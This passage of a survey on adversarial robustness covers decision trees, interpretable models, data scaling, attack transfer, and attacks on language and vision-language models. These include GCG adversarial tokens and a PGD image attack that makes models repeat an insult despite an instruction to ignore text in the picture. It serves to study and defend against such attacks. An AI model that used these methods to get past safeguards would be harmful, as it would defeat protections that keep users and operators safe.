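### Cause or redescription

This explanation risks being circular. An attacker can get a photograph of a dog labeled "cat" when the region that the network labels "cat" is within the perturbation budget of the photograph. Saying that this region lies close to every image therefore restates the weakness in geometric terms. The region's dimension is a different quantity, so its correlation with robust accuracy could be informative, but the way Salvatore and colleagues measure it weakens the evidence.

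In the strict sense, every network's perceptual manifold has all 3,072 dimensions, because confidence changes continuously with the input and any image above the 0.9 threshold is therefore surrounded by a small ball of others above it. The participation ratio instead measures how evenly the samples spread. The samples start as random noise, which spreads evenly in all directions. In a fragile network they hardly need to move before the confidence passes 0.9, so their ratio stays near 3,072 largely because of where the search began. In a robust network, they have to move farther and lose more of their original spread. If the search started from photographs of dogs, a fragile network's "cat" samples would be almost identical to those photographs, and the ratio would probably be far lower. A high participation ratio may therefore be mostly another sign that small changes are enough to reach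 the class.

Adversarial training could also lower the dimension and raise robust accuracy without either causing the other. A better test would be to train networks to have lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds and then attack them with strong methods. The closest experiment so far is Ren and colleagues' layer-by-layer training, which slowed the loss of accuracy under weak attacks and concentrated the variation in the networks' activations in fewer directions from layer to layer. But it controlled distances between activations, not the set of inputs assigned to each class.

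Even if dimension turns out to be a cause, the account of Salvatore and colleagues differs from the view that vulnerability is inevitable. The dimension of the input space is fixed, but training determines which inputs a network classifies as cats. Photographs vary in relatively few directions, and ordinary training does little to control the network's outputs in the other directions. Melamed and colleagues proved this for small networks whose data lie in a flat subspace. High dimension then gives an attacker more directions to use, but the network is vulnerable because training leaves its outputs in those directions largely uncontrolled.

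### When a robust classifier is too hard to compute

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn list four possible reasons why known methods fail to produce robust classifiers. There may be no robust classifier, learning one may take too much data, finding one may take too much computation, or researchers may not have found the right algorithm yet. They argue against the data explanation and show that the computational one is possible.

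They prove that if a suitable robust classifier exists among $N$ candidates, the number of training examples needed to find one that is almost as good grows only with $\log N$, so squaring the number of candidates only doubles the number of examples. The method tests every candidate on the training data under the worst permitted perturbations and keeps the best. If $N$ grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, the number of examples remains manageable, but the search takes exponential time. The bound on examples is compatible with the impossibility result in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, because the family of problems in that paper can grow with the size of the training set, so that $\log N$ grows faster than the number of examples.

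Bubeck and colleagues construct a problem in which an accurate classifier is easy to learn, while a robust one exists but is computationally infeasible to learn. A simple linear classifier separates the two classes, but it relies on a cue that small perturbations can reverse. The robust difference between the classes lies in a few hidden directions, and even there many simple averages are the same for both classes. The proof covers algorithms that learn only from averages over the data, each known with a small error, including gradient descent, which averages gradients over many examples. To withstand even small perturbations, any such algorithm needs a number of averages that grows exponentially with the dimension.

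The proof does not cover algorithms that do not work from averages, such as nearest-neighbour search. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) closed this gap with a different problem. A classifier exists for that problem that can withstand perturbations about as large as the inputs, but if a standard cryptographic assumption holds, no efficient algorithm can learn it.

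Both problems are artificial, and nothing shows that recognising photographs is similarly hard. Human vision suggests that it is not, although evolution may have done much of the search in advance. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen from 45.8% (Mądry and colleagues) to 74.97% (Wu and colleagues), which also fits the fourth possibility better than a fixed computational barrier.

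## Are interpretable models harder to fool?

If opacity makes neural networks vulnerable, models that people can read should be harder to fool. Baniecki and Biecek (2025) note in *Birds look like cars* that this is a common belief about networks designed to be interpretable, but that nobody has tested it comprehensively. Researchers have been testing attacks on simpler readable models for longer. They can also test the link in the other direction, by checking whether robust networks are easier to read.

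### Linear models and rule lists

A linear classifier's weights show exactly how much each input counts. Biggio and colleagues got almost any malicious PDF past their linear detector by adding at most ten keywords, which anyone who could read the weights could have chosen by hand. The gradient of a linear score is the same for every file, so the attack always started by adding the same keyword, usually "/Linearized".

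A neural network in the same study seemed much more robust, but mainly because its gradient was close to zero for many malicious files, which gave the attack no direction to follow. The attack worked better when it also made the files more like typical harmless ones. The less readable model's apparent advantage was therefore partly due to a weakness in the attack.

Making a linear model easier to read can make it easier to fool. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) trained two linear models to tell handwritten 2s from 6s. Both misclassified 1.5% of test images, but the one trained with a penalty that favours sparse weights was significantly easier to fool. They attribute this to its large weights being concentrated on a few pixels.

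The effect of sparsity on robustness depends on how the attacker's changes are limited. Suppose a sparse model gives one pixel a weight of 1, and a dense model gives 100 pixels a weight of 0.01 each. An attacker who can change the pixels by a total of 0.5 can move the sparse model's score by 0.5 but the dense model's by only 0.005. An attacker who can change every pixel by 0.5 can move both scores by 0.5.

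Rule lists are chains of if-then statements, such as "if the applicant has defaulted before, refuse; otherwise, if they own a home, approve". Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, prove that short lists are fragile. If each rule checks one yes-or-no feature, flipping a single feature can change the decision. Here, changing the record of past defaults turns any approval into a refusal. However, a real default might justify the refusal. Hsu and colleagues keep the original label after the change because they do not know the true one, so some of these attacks may not produce adversarial examples in the strict sense.

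### A decision tree with one weak threshold

A decision tree tests one feature at a time and gives its answer at the end of a branch, called a leaf. For example, a tree might classify tumours by size and irregularity, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Its input might be a tumour with size 0.45 and irregularity 0.30.

| Size | Irregularity | Answer | Change needed to reach this leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
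| At most 0.5 | At most 0.6 | Benign | None |
| At most 0.5 | Above 0.6 | Malignant | Irregularity up by 0.30 |
| Above 0.5 | At most 0.2 | Benign | Size up by 0.05, irregularity down by 0.10 |
| Above 0.5 | Above 0.2 | Malignant | Size up by 0.05 |

The tree outputs "benign", but an attacker who raises the size by just over 0.05 changes the output to "malignant". The tree is this easy to fool even though a doctor could follow every step it takes, because its output changes abruptly at the threshold.

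Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) show in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* that two equally readable trees can differ greatly in robustness. Each tree in their example has a single split, on a different feature. The first classifies eight of ten points correctly, but all ten lie so close to its threshold that an attacker can make it misclassify every one. The second classifies only seven correctly, but the same attack doesn't reduce that number.

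Training normally picks the threshold that best separates the examples as they are. Chen and colleagues instead looked for the threshold that scored best after an attacker had moved each example by up to a set amount. They compared the two methods on small data sets with 8 to 34 features, each scaled to between 0 and 1. The table gives the average size, in the max norm, of the smallest change that fooled each tree.

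| Data | Ordinary tree: accuracy / smallest change | Robust tree: accuracy / smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 94.2% / 0.173 | 94.8% / 0.463 |
| Diabetes | 74.7% / 0.060 | 68.8% / 0.203 |
| Ionosphere (radar signals) | 92.9% / 0.096 | 98.6% / 0.358 |

The two trees in each pair had the same depth, at most five, so they should be about equally easy to read. But the robust trees withstood changes about three times as large because training chose their thresholds differently.

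Developers often combine many trees to improve accuracy. Kantchelian and colleagues tested such ensembles, including one of 1,000 boosted trees, on the 2s and 6s. Each boosted tree is trained to correct the errors of those before it. The boosted trees and a neural network both had an error rate of 0.25%. Across four measures of the size of a change, the tree ensembles were the easiest models to fool. Chen and colleagues later put the smallest max-norm change needed to fool boosted trees on this task at 0.064 on average. Their training method raised that average to 0.315.

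This comparison may make the neural network look more robust than it is, because Kantchelian and colleagues computed the smallest successful change exactly for the trees but used a gradient attack on the network that could miss smaller ones. Also, no one can really read 1,000 trees. The result shows that building a model from readable parts does not make it robust, but it is weaker evidence about models that are readable as a whole.

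### Exact answers for the defender

The tumour table also proves that no change smaller than 0.05 can fool the tree on that input, because it covers every leaf. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, turn this calculation into a general method. The inputs that reach leaf $i$ form a box $B_i$, with one interval for each feature. If $d_t(x,B_i)$ is the distance from feature $t$ of input $x$ to its interval, the smallest change that fools the tree is

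$$r^*=\min_{i:\,v_i\neq y}\ \max_t\ d_t(x,B_i),$$

where $v_i$ is the answer at leaf $i$ and $y$ is the correct label. The time this takes grows only in proportion to the size of the tree. A defender can therefore calculate a tree's robust accuracy exactly on a set of test inputs, whereas attacks on a network give only an upper bound.

Ensembles are much harder to check because an attacker can exploit combinations of leaves from different trees. Finding the smallest change that fools the model is NP-complete both for tree ensembles and for networks of rectified linear units, so no known method is fast in every case. Faster methods can sometimes still give good lower bounds. For 200 robustly trained trees on MNIST, one such method from the verification paper guaranteed 78% accuracy against changes of up to 0.2 per pixel. It took 12.6 seconds per image, compared with about ten minutes for an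 exact method. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) restricts the form of the ensemble so that exact checks become fast. According to *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025), exact checks are generally possible for decision trees, although they take a lot of computation, but not for state-of-the-art neural networks.

The model's simple structure helps the defender, and often makes the model readable too. A tree with a million leaves would be too large for a person to read, but a computer could still check it quickly. Simple structure makes weaknesses easier to measure and repair, but it doesn't guarantee robustness, since an exact calculation can just as easily show that a tree is fragile.

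### Robust networks are easier to read

Adversarial training also seems to make networks easier to interpret. Tsipras and colleagues plotted how strongly each pixel affected the loss. The plots looked like noise for ordinary networks but showed edges and other visible parts of the object for adversarially trained ones. In 2019, Logan Engstrom and colleagues found that the internal features of robust networks were also much easier to visualise in a form people could describe. Gorton and Lewis attribute this to reduced superposition. Robust boosted trees show a similar effect. Fooling them on MNIST took such large changes that Chen and colleagues could vaguely make out an 8 in one altered digit.

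In the problem that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, the ordinary classifier uses thousands of weak cues, so a plot of its weights would show no clear pattern. The robust classifier uses one strong cue, which a person could easily pick out. This suggests that a robust classifier is easier to read because it doesn't use fragile cues, even if nobody trained it to be readable.

In 2019, Christian Etmann and colleagues linked readability to the distance from the decision boundary. They measured how well the gradient of a network's score $s(x)$ lines up with the image itself:

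$$\alpha(x)=\frac{|x^\top\nabla s(x)|}{\|\nabla s(x)\|}.$$

For a linear classifier with $s(x)=w^\top x$, the gradient is $w$, so this becomes $|w^\top x|/\|w\|$, which is the Euclidean distance from $x$ to the boundary. The two quantities therefore always rise together in a linear model, and it makes no sense to ask which causes the other. Etmann and colleagues found a similar but weaker relation in neural networks, whose gradients change between $x$ and the boundary.

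Alignment with the image is also a narrow measure of readability. A gradient identical to the image would get the highest possible score for that image, but it would not explain why the network chose "dog" over "cat".

### Does training for clear gradients help?

In 2018, Andrew Ross and Finale Doshi-Velez trained networks with a penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the input:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\,\|\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\|_2^2\Big].$$

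Their networks resisted several attacks better than ordinary ones, and their gradients were easier to interpret. But the penalty acts directly on robustness. For a small Euclidean budget $\varepsilon$, the worst perturbation raises the loss by about

$$\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\|_2,$$

so a smaller gradient means less damage whether or not anyone can interpret it. Halving every entry of the gradient would halve this damage, while a plot that rescales the values to a fixed range would look exactly the same. The experiment therefore cannot show that clarity itself improves robustness.

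*Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?* (Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer, 2025) cites later studies in which training for interpretable gradients also made networks more robust. One of these, by Adam Noack and colleagues (2021), trained networks to have gradients that matched a readable pattern and were small, so it too combined the two possible causes.

A small gradient can also be misleading. With the usual loss for two classes, $L=\log(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the correct class's lead in score, the slope with respect to $m$ has size $1/(1+e^m)$. Suppose $m$ is 1 and falls by 1 for each unit the input moves towards the boundary. The loss gradient then has length 0.27. If the network multiplies all its scores by 10, $m$ becomes 10 and the gradient shrinks to 0.00045, but the boundary is still one unit away. An attack that follows the loss gradient could stall because of rounding errors,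 much as Biggio's attack stalled on flat regions. Chen and colleagues note that attackers have broken many defences that worked by obscuring gradients. A test of gradient penalties therefore needs attacks that work on the scores directly or don't use gradients.

### Networks built around human concepts

Hoedt and colleagues ran a better-controlled test of readability, using networks that rate the emotions in film music. Their interpretable model, a concept bottleneck, first scores each clip on seven concepts, such as melodiousness and dissonance, then uses a linear layer to rate eight emotions from those scores. For comparison, they trained a network with the same seven-unit layer but no concept labels, a more conventional network, and adversarially trained versions of both.

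Under attack, the concept model's errors grew much less than those of the two ordinary networks and about as much as those of the adversarially trained ones. The ordinary network with the same architecture was vulnerable, so the narrow layer alone cannot explain the result. The concept model was slightly less accurate on clean music, where its ratings had an average correlation of 0.67 with human ratings, compared with 0.70 and 0.73 for the ordinary networks.

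However, the concept labels came from 5,000 clips, while the ordinary networks were trained on only 360. The concept model may have been more robust because it was trained on more music or on a second task. The attack was also crude, because each step was twice the perturbation budget and so pushed the altered values to one end of their permitted range. Smaller steps could have reached values in between and might have found more damaging changes. Hoedt and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one model and one task.

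Other evidence suggests that interpretable models can still be fooled. Baniecki and Biecek describe earlier work in which simple adversarial examples broke a prototype network, a design that explains its answer by pointing to similar parts of training images. They also replaced the prototypes of a bird classifier with parts of cars. The classifier still identified bird species with 85% accuracy, but it explained its answers with pictures of cars. Only the last steps of prototype networks and concept bottlenecks are readable. An ordinary deep network still has to turn pixels or sound into prototypes or concepts, and an attacker can target that network.

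*Causal Interpretability for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) claims that its model is more robust because it is more interpretable. But one of its measures of interpretability is the number of attack steps needed to reduce accuracy to 40%. A model that withstands more steps counts as more interpretable by definition, so a correlation between robustness and this measure is not evidence that interpretability causes robustness.

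### Separating clarity from robustness

There is stronger evidence that robust training makes models interpretable than that interpretability makes them robust. Adversarial training can produce clearer gradients and features than ordinary training with the same architecture and original images. Linear models and small decision trees are interpretable but easy to fool. The evidence that concept labels improve robustness comes from an experiment that also changed the amount of data, so the labels may not have caused the improvement. Interpretability might still make deep networks more robust if it forced them to rely on cues that people use, since most of those cues survive small perturbations.

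To test this, researchers could train four versions of one network on the same images, with gradients that are either clear or noisy and either large or small. They would then attack all four with methods that do not use the loss gradient. If clear gradients improved robustness only when they were also small, clarity would not be the cause. Researchers also need a better measure of readability, such as how well people can predict the network's answers to new images after studying its explanations.

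Concept bottlenecks need a different control. Hoedt's comparison network could learn from the same 5,000 clips, but with labels that mean little to a listener, such as the energy in seven arbitrary frequency bands. If it resisted attack as well as the concept model, the extra training would explain the concept model's gain. If it were as easy to fool as the ordinary networks, that would be the first good evidence that learning human concepts makes a network harder to fool.

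## Does more or better-curated data make models robust?

Correcting wrong labels in the training data removes only part of a network's vulnerability to adversarial inputs. The training set can also be too small. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that learning to classify robustly can take many more examples than learning to classify accurately, even when every label is right.

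### One example or twenty

Their main model has two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and each input is a class pattern buried in noise:

$$x=y\,\theta+\sigma g .$$

The pattern $\theta$ has $d$ entries, $g$ is random noise with variance 1 in each entry, and $\sigma$ sets the noise level. For example, suppose every entry of $\theta$ is $+1$ or $-1$, $d=3{,}072$, as for a CIFAR-10 image, and $\sigma^2=20$. The noise in each entry is then about 4.5 times the signal, and guessing the class from a single entry is right only 59% of the time.

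A learner with one labelled example $(x_1,y_1)$ can use $w=y_1x_1$ as the weights of a linear classifier. The score $y\,w^\top x$ is positive when the classifier labels a new input $x$ correctly. Its average is about $d=3{,}072$, because the pattern in $w$ matches the pattern in $x$. Noise gives it a standard deviation of about $\sigma\sqrt{d(1+\sigma^2)}\approx1{,}140$. The average is therefore 2.7 standard deviations above zero, so one example is enough for more than 99% accuracy.

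An attacker with a max-norm budget $\varepsilon$ can lower the score by $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. The weights average about 3.7 in size, most of which is noise copied from the single example. The noise mostly cancels out on ordinary inputs, but the attacker can make all of it lower the score. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, the score falls by about 5,600, which takes it far below zero.

Averaging $y_ix_i$ over $n$ examples divides the noise in each weight by $\sqrt n$. The approximate results for this example are as follows.

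| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% | 1% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 72% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 98% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

While noise dominates the weights, their average size is about $0.8\,\sigma/\sqrt n$. The attack fails on a typical input only if

$$0.8\,\varepsilon\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}<1,\quad\text{or}\quad n>0.64\,\varepsilon^2\sigma^2 .$$

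One training example is enough for good clean accuracy as long as the noise variance $\sigma^2$ is no more than a fixed fraction of $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of input values. At that noise level, the number of examples needed for robustness to perturbations of size $\varepsilon$ grows in proportion to $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$. An ImageNet picture of the usual size has 49 times as many input values as a CIFAR-10 image, so under this model robustness would take seven times as many examples for the same $\varepsilon$.

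Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no training algorithm can do much better when $d$ is large. After $n$ examples, a learner has a best estimate of $\theta$. An attacker who makes the same estimate can subtract it from every input of class $+1$ and add it to every input of class $-1$. The two classes then look identical to the learner, which can only guess. This attack stays within the budget if no entry of the estimate is larger than $\varepsilon$, which is very likely when $n$ is below a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$.

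This lower bound is weak for inputs of moderate size. With 3,072 entries and the noise level above, it does not rule out a better method that learns a robust classifier from one example. It begins to rule this out at roughly 40,000 entries, if the noise grows with $d$. Still, the model shows that too little data can be enough on its own to make a classifier vulnerable to adversarial inputs, since all the labels in the model are correct and a linear classifier is the best choice for it.

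### When rounding replaces data

In a second model, every input value is $+1$ or $-1$, and noise flips some of them. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each value to the nearer of $+1$ and $-1$ erases any perturbation smaller than 1, so one example is enough for both standard and robust accuracy.

The amount of data a network needs to become robust depends on its architecture and on how the images encode their content. Schmidt and colleagues put a fixed thresholding layer at the front of a network trained on MNIST, whose digits are almost entirely black and white, and it needed far fewer training images to become robust. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose pixels take many intermediate values. This difference may partly explain why pushing CIFAR-10's pixel values towards the extremes made networks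 much more robust in the experiments of Ding and colleagues.

The same gap between clean and robust accuracy appears with real photographs. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer examples than robust accuracy did.

### Hundreds of millions of generated images

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers now add images generated by diffusion models. Wu and colleagues tested how much this helps by training the same transformer, for the same number of rounds, on different mixtures of real and generated images. Trained on real images alone, it had 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. When nine tenths of the images came from a pool of 50 million generated ones, these figures rose to 94.4% and 73.8%. With generated images alone, accuracy under attack was almost the same, at 73.6%.

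This is some of the clearest evidence that a shortage of data contributes to vulnerability, because the researchers changed only the images. But clean accuracy rose about as much as robust accuracy. The transformer was probably overfitting badly on the small training set, and a convolutional network might gain less.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tried to predict how far this approach can go. They adversarially trained WideResNets of eight sizes on up to 100 million generated images and fitted the test loss, which combines errors on clean and attacked images, with the formula

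$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E .$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow, and $E$ is the loss that remains however large they become.

Image quality affects both $B$ and $E$. Bartoldson and colleagues measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero when they match. In one version of the formula, the remaining loss was 0.56 for images with an FID of 1.76 and 0.48 for perfect images. Better images can therefore reduce the loss that would remain however many images of the same quality were added.

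The formulas also showed how to divide a fixed amount of computation between the network and its data. One network had less than a third as many parameters as the earlier record holder but trained on more images, using the same total computation. It scored 71.59% under AutoAttack, compared with the record holder's 70.69%. With more computation and 500 million training images, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images.

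They predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect images. Getting close to that limit would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, several hundred million times as many as their best network used. These predictions extrapolate far beyond the trained networks and assume that architectures and training methods do not improve.

Progress has been slow since then. *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 networks on RobustBench, the standard public leaderboard, for CIFAR-10 and a max-norm budget of 8/255, and none dated from after 2024. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed the network of Bartoldson and colleagues first. Wu and colleagues reported 74.97% in 2025, which would rank above it by only 1.3 points.

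### Attacked images that also fool people

A perfect score may be impossible at this budget, because some attacked images no longer match their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their team classify the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. The three people were right on about 64% of them on average, roughly 25 points lower than on the unaltered versions.

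The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters chose the original label, or if one chose it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, some because they had become too ambiguous to recognise. In 39% of the invalid images, most raters made the same mistake as the network because the attack had made the image look like the wrong class. Such images are not adversarial examples in the strict sense.

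Assuming people would recognise every image that the network got right, their average accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%. This is close to the predicted plateau, but the agreement could be a coincidence, because the human figure comes from three raters and one network's attacked images, while the plateau comes from extrapolating a curve. The 90.46% figure also doesn't measure how well people withstand attack, because the attacker designed the images to fool the network. An attack aimed at people might fool them more often.

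Invalid images also account for only part of the network's errors. Leaving them out raises its robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%, so most of the gap between the network and people remains. Invalid images explain even less of the errors of ordinary networks, which fail at much smaller perturbations that leave the pictures looking unchanged.

### Volume, curation and visible changes

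Most large image models never train on attacked images, so their robustness has to come from ordinary data. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared 36 such models, trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Their tests included altered colours, geometric patterns laid over photographs, and blurred or artistic versions of objects. The attack success rate is the share of images a model gets right before the change and wrong after it.

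Across the 36 models, ten times as much training data went with a success rate 3.2 points lower, and ten times as many parameters with one 13.4 points lower. But developers usually train larger models on more data, and the two quantities had a correlation of 0.59. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both at once, they got

$$\text{success rate}=137.67-0.46\log_{10}(\text{images})-12.53\log_{10}(\text{parameters}).$$

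The largest training set has about 18,000 times as many images as the smallest. The single-factor fit associates this difference with a fall of 13.5 points, but the joint fit associates it with a fall of only 2.0. The second figure is uncertain too, because correlated factors are hard to separate with just 36 models. Among CLIP models with the same architecture, those trained on more images were almost always more robust, which suggests that more data does help when other things are similar.

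Curation may matter more than quantity. DINOv2, a family of models that learn from images without labels, was trained on 142 million curated pictures. Attacks succeeded least often against its largest model, at 10.3%. SigLIP models, which learned from about 155 times as many images and their captions, came close but did not beat it. The largest DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 models both have about 1.14 billion parameters, so size does not explain the result, but their different training methods might. To isolate the effect of curation, researchers would have to train the same model by the same method on curated and uncurated collections of equal size.

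These tests used visible changes rather than small worst-case perturbations, and the attacker had no access to the model's gradients. Zimmerli and colleagues acknowledge that the trends may not hold for gradient attacks, and there is good reason to doubt that they do. LLaVA-v1.5, an open model that answers questions about pictures, processes them with a CLIP network trained on hundreds of millions of images. In McDonald, Lei and colleagues' *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (2025), its accuracy on one set of questions was 0% under a gradient attack on the pictures. Replacing the CLIP network with an adversarially fine-tuned version raised accuracy to 23%. A related model trained adversarially at every stage, beginning with a web-scale collection of images, reached 61%. A huge training set seems to protect against small perturbations mainly when the model also trains on attacked versions of the data.

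### Larger language models

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) asked in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* whether size alone protects language models. They trained models from two families to classify text, for example as spam or not, and attacked them by adding a few meaningless tokens. Their strongest attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses gradients to choose which tokens to try.

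Larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model, which has 7.6 million parameters, and less than 20% of the time against one with about 12 billion. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. In a task that compared the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

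Adversarial training worked much better. On several tasks, five rounds cut attack success from over 90% to under 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach the same level, although each round took more compute. They also resisted attacks better when the attacker put the added tokens near the end of the text instead of at the very end. Adversarial training did not reliably help models of any size when the tokens came at the beginning.

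Canale (October 2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, used the data that Howe and colleagues had released to measure how the cost of defence grows with size. Canale registered the analysis plan before looking at any results. The cost was the computation needed to bring GCG's success on the spam task down to 10% or less, without losing more than two points of clean accuracy. For a model with $N$ parameters, it grew as

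$$C_{\text{defence}}\propto N^{0.60},$$

with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. Making a model ten times as large therefore made its defence about four times as expensive. The cost of pretraining rose tenfold, because every Pythia model had read the same amount of text. As a share of pretraining, defence fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest, which had 2.6 billion parameters.

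The true exponent may be higher, because the training recipe changed with size. The smallest model went through 60 rounds of training against attacks that strengthened slowly, while the largest went through only five. Among the four smallest models, which shared a recipe, the estimate was 0.25, but the interval ran from $-0.37$ to 0.87. The choice of training attack mattered more than size. No model trained against randomly chosen tokens reached the 10% target against GCG.

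### Spending computation on the answer

A developer can also let a trained model reason for longer before it answers, which uses more inference compute. In 2025, Wojciech Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI found that longer reasoning reduced the success rate of many text attacks towards zero. It helped much less with images. According to McDonald and colleagues, attacked images fooled a version of OpenAI's o1 model 46% of the time at first, and 39% of the time with the most reasoning tested.

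McDonald and colleagues suspected that reasoning helps only if the model can still make sense of the attacked input. They showed three models a picture containing an insulting sentence and used PGD to make each model repeat the insult. In some runs, they also instructed the model to ignore any text in the picture. They measured robustness by the attacker's loss, which is high when the model assigns the insult a low probability.

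For the most robust of the three models, the warning raised this loss after 300 steps from 12.4 to 21.1. It made almost no difference for the moderately robust model (7.0 and 7.2), and the attack on the ordinary model succeeded despite the warning. Each result averages only two runs. In a test with a reasoning model, longer reasoning also improved robustness much more after the researchers had adversarially trained the part that processes images. Inference compute therefore seems to help most when training has already made a model robust, and cannot easily replace that training.

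### Fewer weaknesses or costlier attacks

For language models, evidence so far indicates that scale increases the computation an attack needs but does not remove the vulnerability. Canale's measurement held the attacker's effort fixed at 128 rounds of GCG, but a real attacker can keep searching. Howe and colleagues found that attack success rose smoothly with the computation used for the attack, even after adversarial training. At every model size, an attacker could offset a doubling of the defender's computation with a smaller proportional increase in their own. This advantage shrank as models grew, so it might eventually pass to defenders, but only if the trend continues well beyond the models tested.

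More data seems to remove some of the weakness in image classifiers, at least within a fixed perturbation budget. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD many times, and their results suggest that extra searching within the budget gains an attacker little. The rise in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 therefore probably means that many images no longer have an adversarial example within 8/255. An attacker allowed larger changes can still find one for many of these images.

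## What the transfer of attacks between models shows

An attacker who cannot see a model's weights can design an attack on another model and hope that it transfers. This would rarely work if each network had its own random defects, so if attacks do transfer, the networks must have something in common. Researchers can identify it by varying what the networks share.

| Suspected cause | Where attacks should transfer |
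|---|---|
| Random defects of one network | Nowhere, except by chance |
| Memorised wrong labels | Between networks trained on the same mislabelled examples |
| Fragile cues in the data | Between networks that learned the same cues, whatever their architecture |
| Architecture | Between networks of the same design, whatever their data |
| Superposition | Between networks whose features overlap in the same pattern |

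How well an attack transfers between two linear classifiers depends on the angle $\theta$ between their weight vectors. Suppose an input lies at distance $m$ from each classifier's decision boundary. The shortest attack on one classifier has length $m$, but it moves the input only $m\cos\theta$ towards the other's boundary. To fool both, an attack in the same direction must be $1/\cos\theta$ times as long. For CIFAR-10 images, $\cos\theta$ is typically about 0.018 if the weight vectors point in unrelated directions, so the attack would have to be about 55 times as long.

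High-dimensional geometry may explain why every image has errors nearby, but not why those errors lie in the same direction for two networks. The survey *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) attributes transfer to overlap between the directions in which different models are vulnerable, and cites an estimate of 25 such directions for MNIST. If each model's 25 directions were random, only about 3% of the squared length of an attack on one model would lie in the other's set, so a large overlap needs a common cause. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks behave much like linear classifiers, which learn similar weights when they train on the same task.

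### Separate training sets and different kinds of model

Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained three small networks. Two had different layer sizes but were trained on the same half. The third had the same layer sizes as one of these but was trained on the other half. They found the smallest changes to the test images that fooled each network, then tried the same changes on the other two networks, both at their original size (about 0.06 per pixel) and enlarged to 0.1.

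| The two networks | Error under the original changes | Error under the enlarged changes |
|---|---|---|
| Same half, different layer sizes | 6% and 26% | 96% and 98% |
| Different halves, same layer sizes | 6% and 8% | 27% and 43% |
| Different halves, different layer sizes | 5% and 8% | 22% and 50% |

Each cell has two figures because attacks made on each model were tested on the other. Random noise of size 0.1 caused less than 3% error, so the direction of the change mattered, not just its size. Training on the same images helped attacks transfer much more than having the same layer sizes did. However, changing the layer sizes alters the architecture only slightly, and both halves of the training data came from the same collection.

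The model of Schmidt and colleagues, in which each example is a class pattern buried in noise, suggests why separate halves reduce transfer without preventing it. If two linear classifiers each average $n$ different examples, the cosine between their weights is about

$$\frac{1}{1+\sigma^2/n},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and every entry of the pattern is $+1$ or $-1$. With $\sigma^2=20$, the cosine is 0.05 for one example each, 0.5 for 20 and 0.83 for 100. Both classifiers learn the pattern, but each also copies noise from its own examples, and an attack that exploits this noise does not transfer.

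Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, compared models with less in common. They trained five models of each kind on separate sets of 10,000 MNIST images. Attacks designed on one logistic regression fooled the others more than 94% of the time, while for deep networks the figure was at least 49%. They then trained one model of each kind on all 50,000 images. Attacks designed on the logistic regression fooled a decision tree 87.4% of the time. The deep network was the hardest to fool, misclassifying between 0.8% and 38.3% of the attacked images depending on which model the attack was designed on. The highest figure was for attacks designed on the deep network itself.

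A logistic regression and a decision tree have almost nothing in common except their data and task, so transfer does not require a shared architecture. But the transfer rates may be somewhat inflated, because the attack on the logistic regression could change each pixel by 0.25. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) warns that even a budget of 16/255, a quarter of that size, can lower accuracy just by damaging the image. Decision trees can also be so fragile that random noise of the same size might often fool them.

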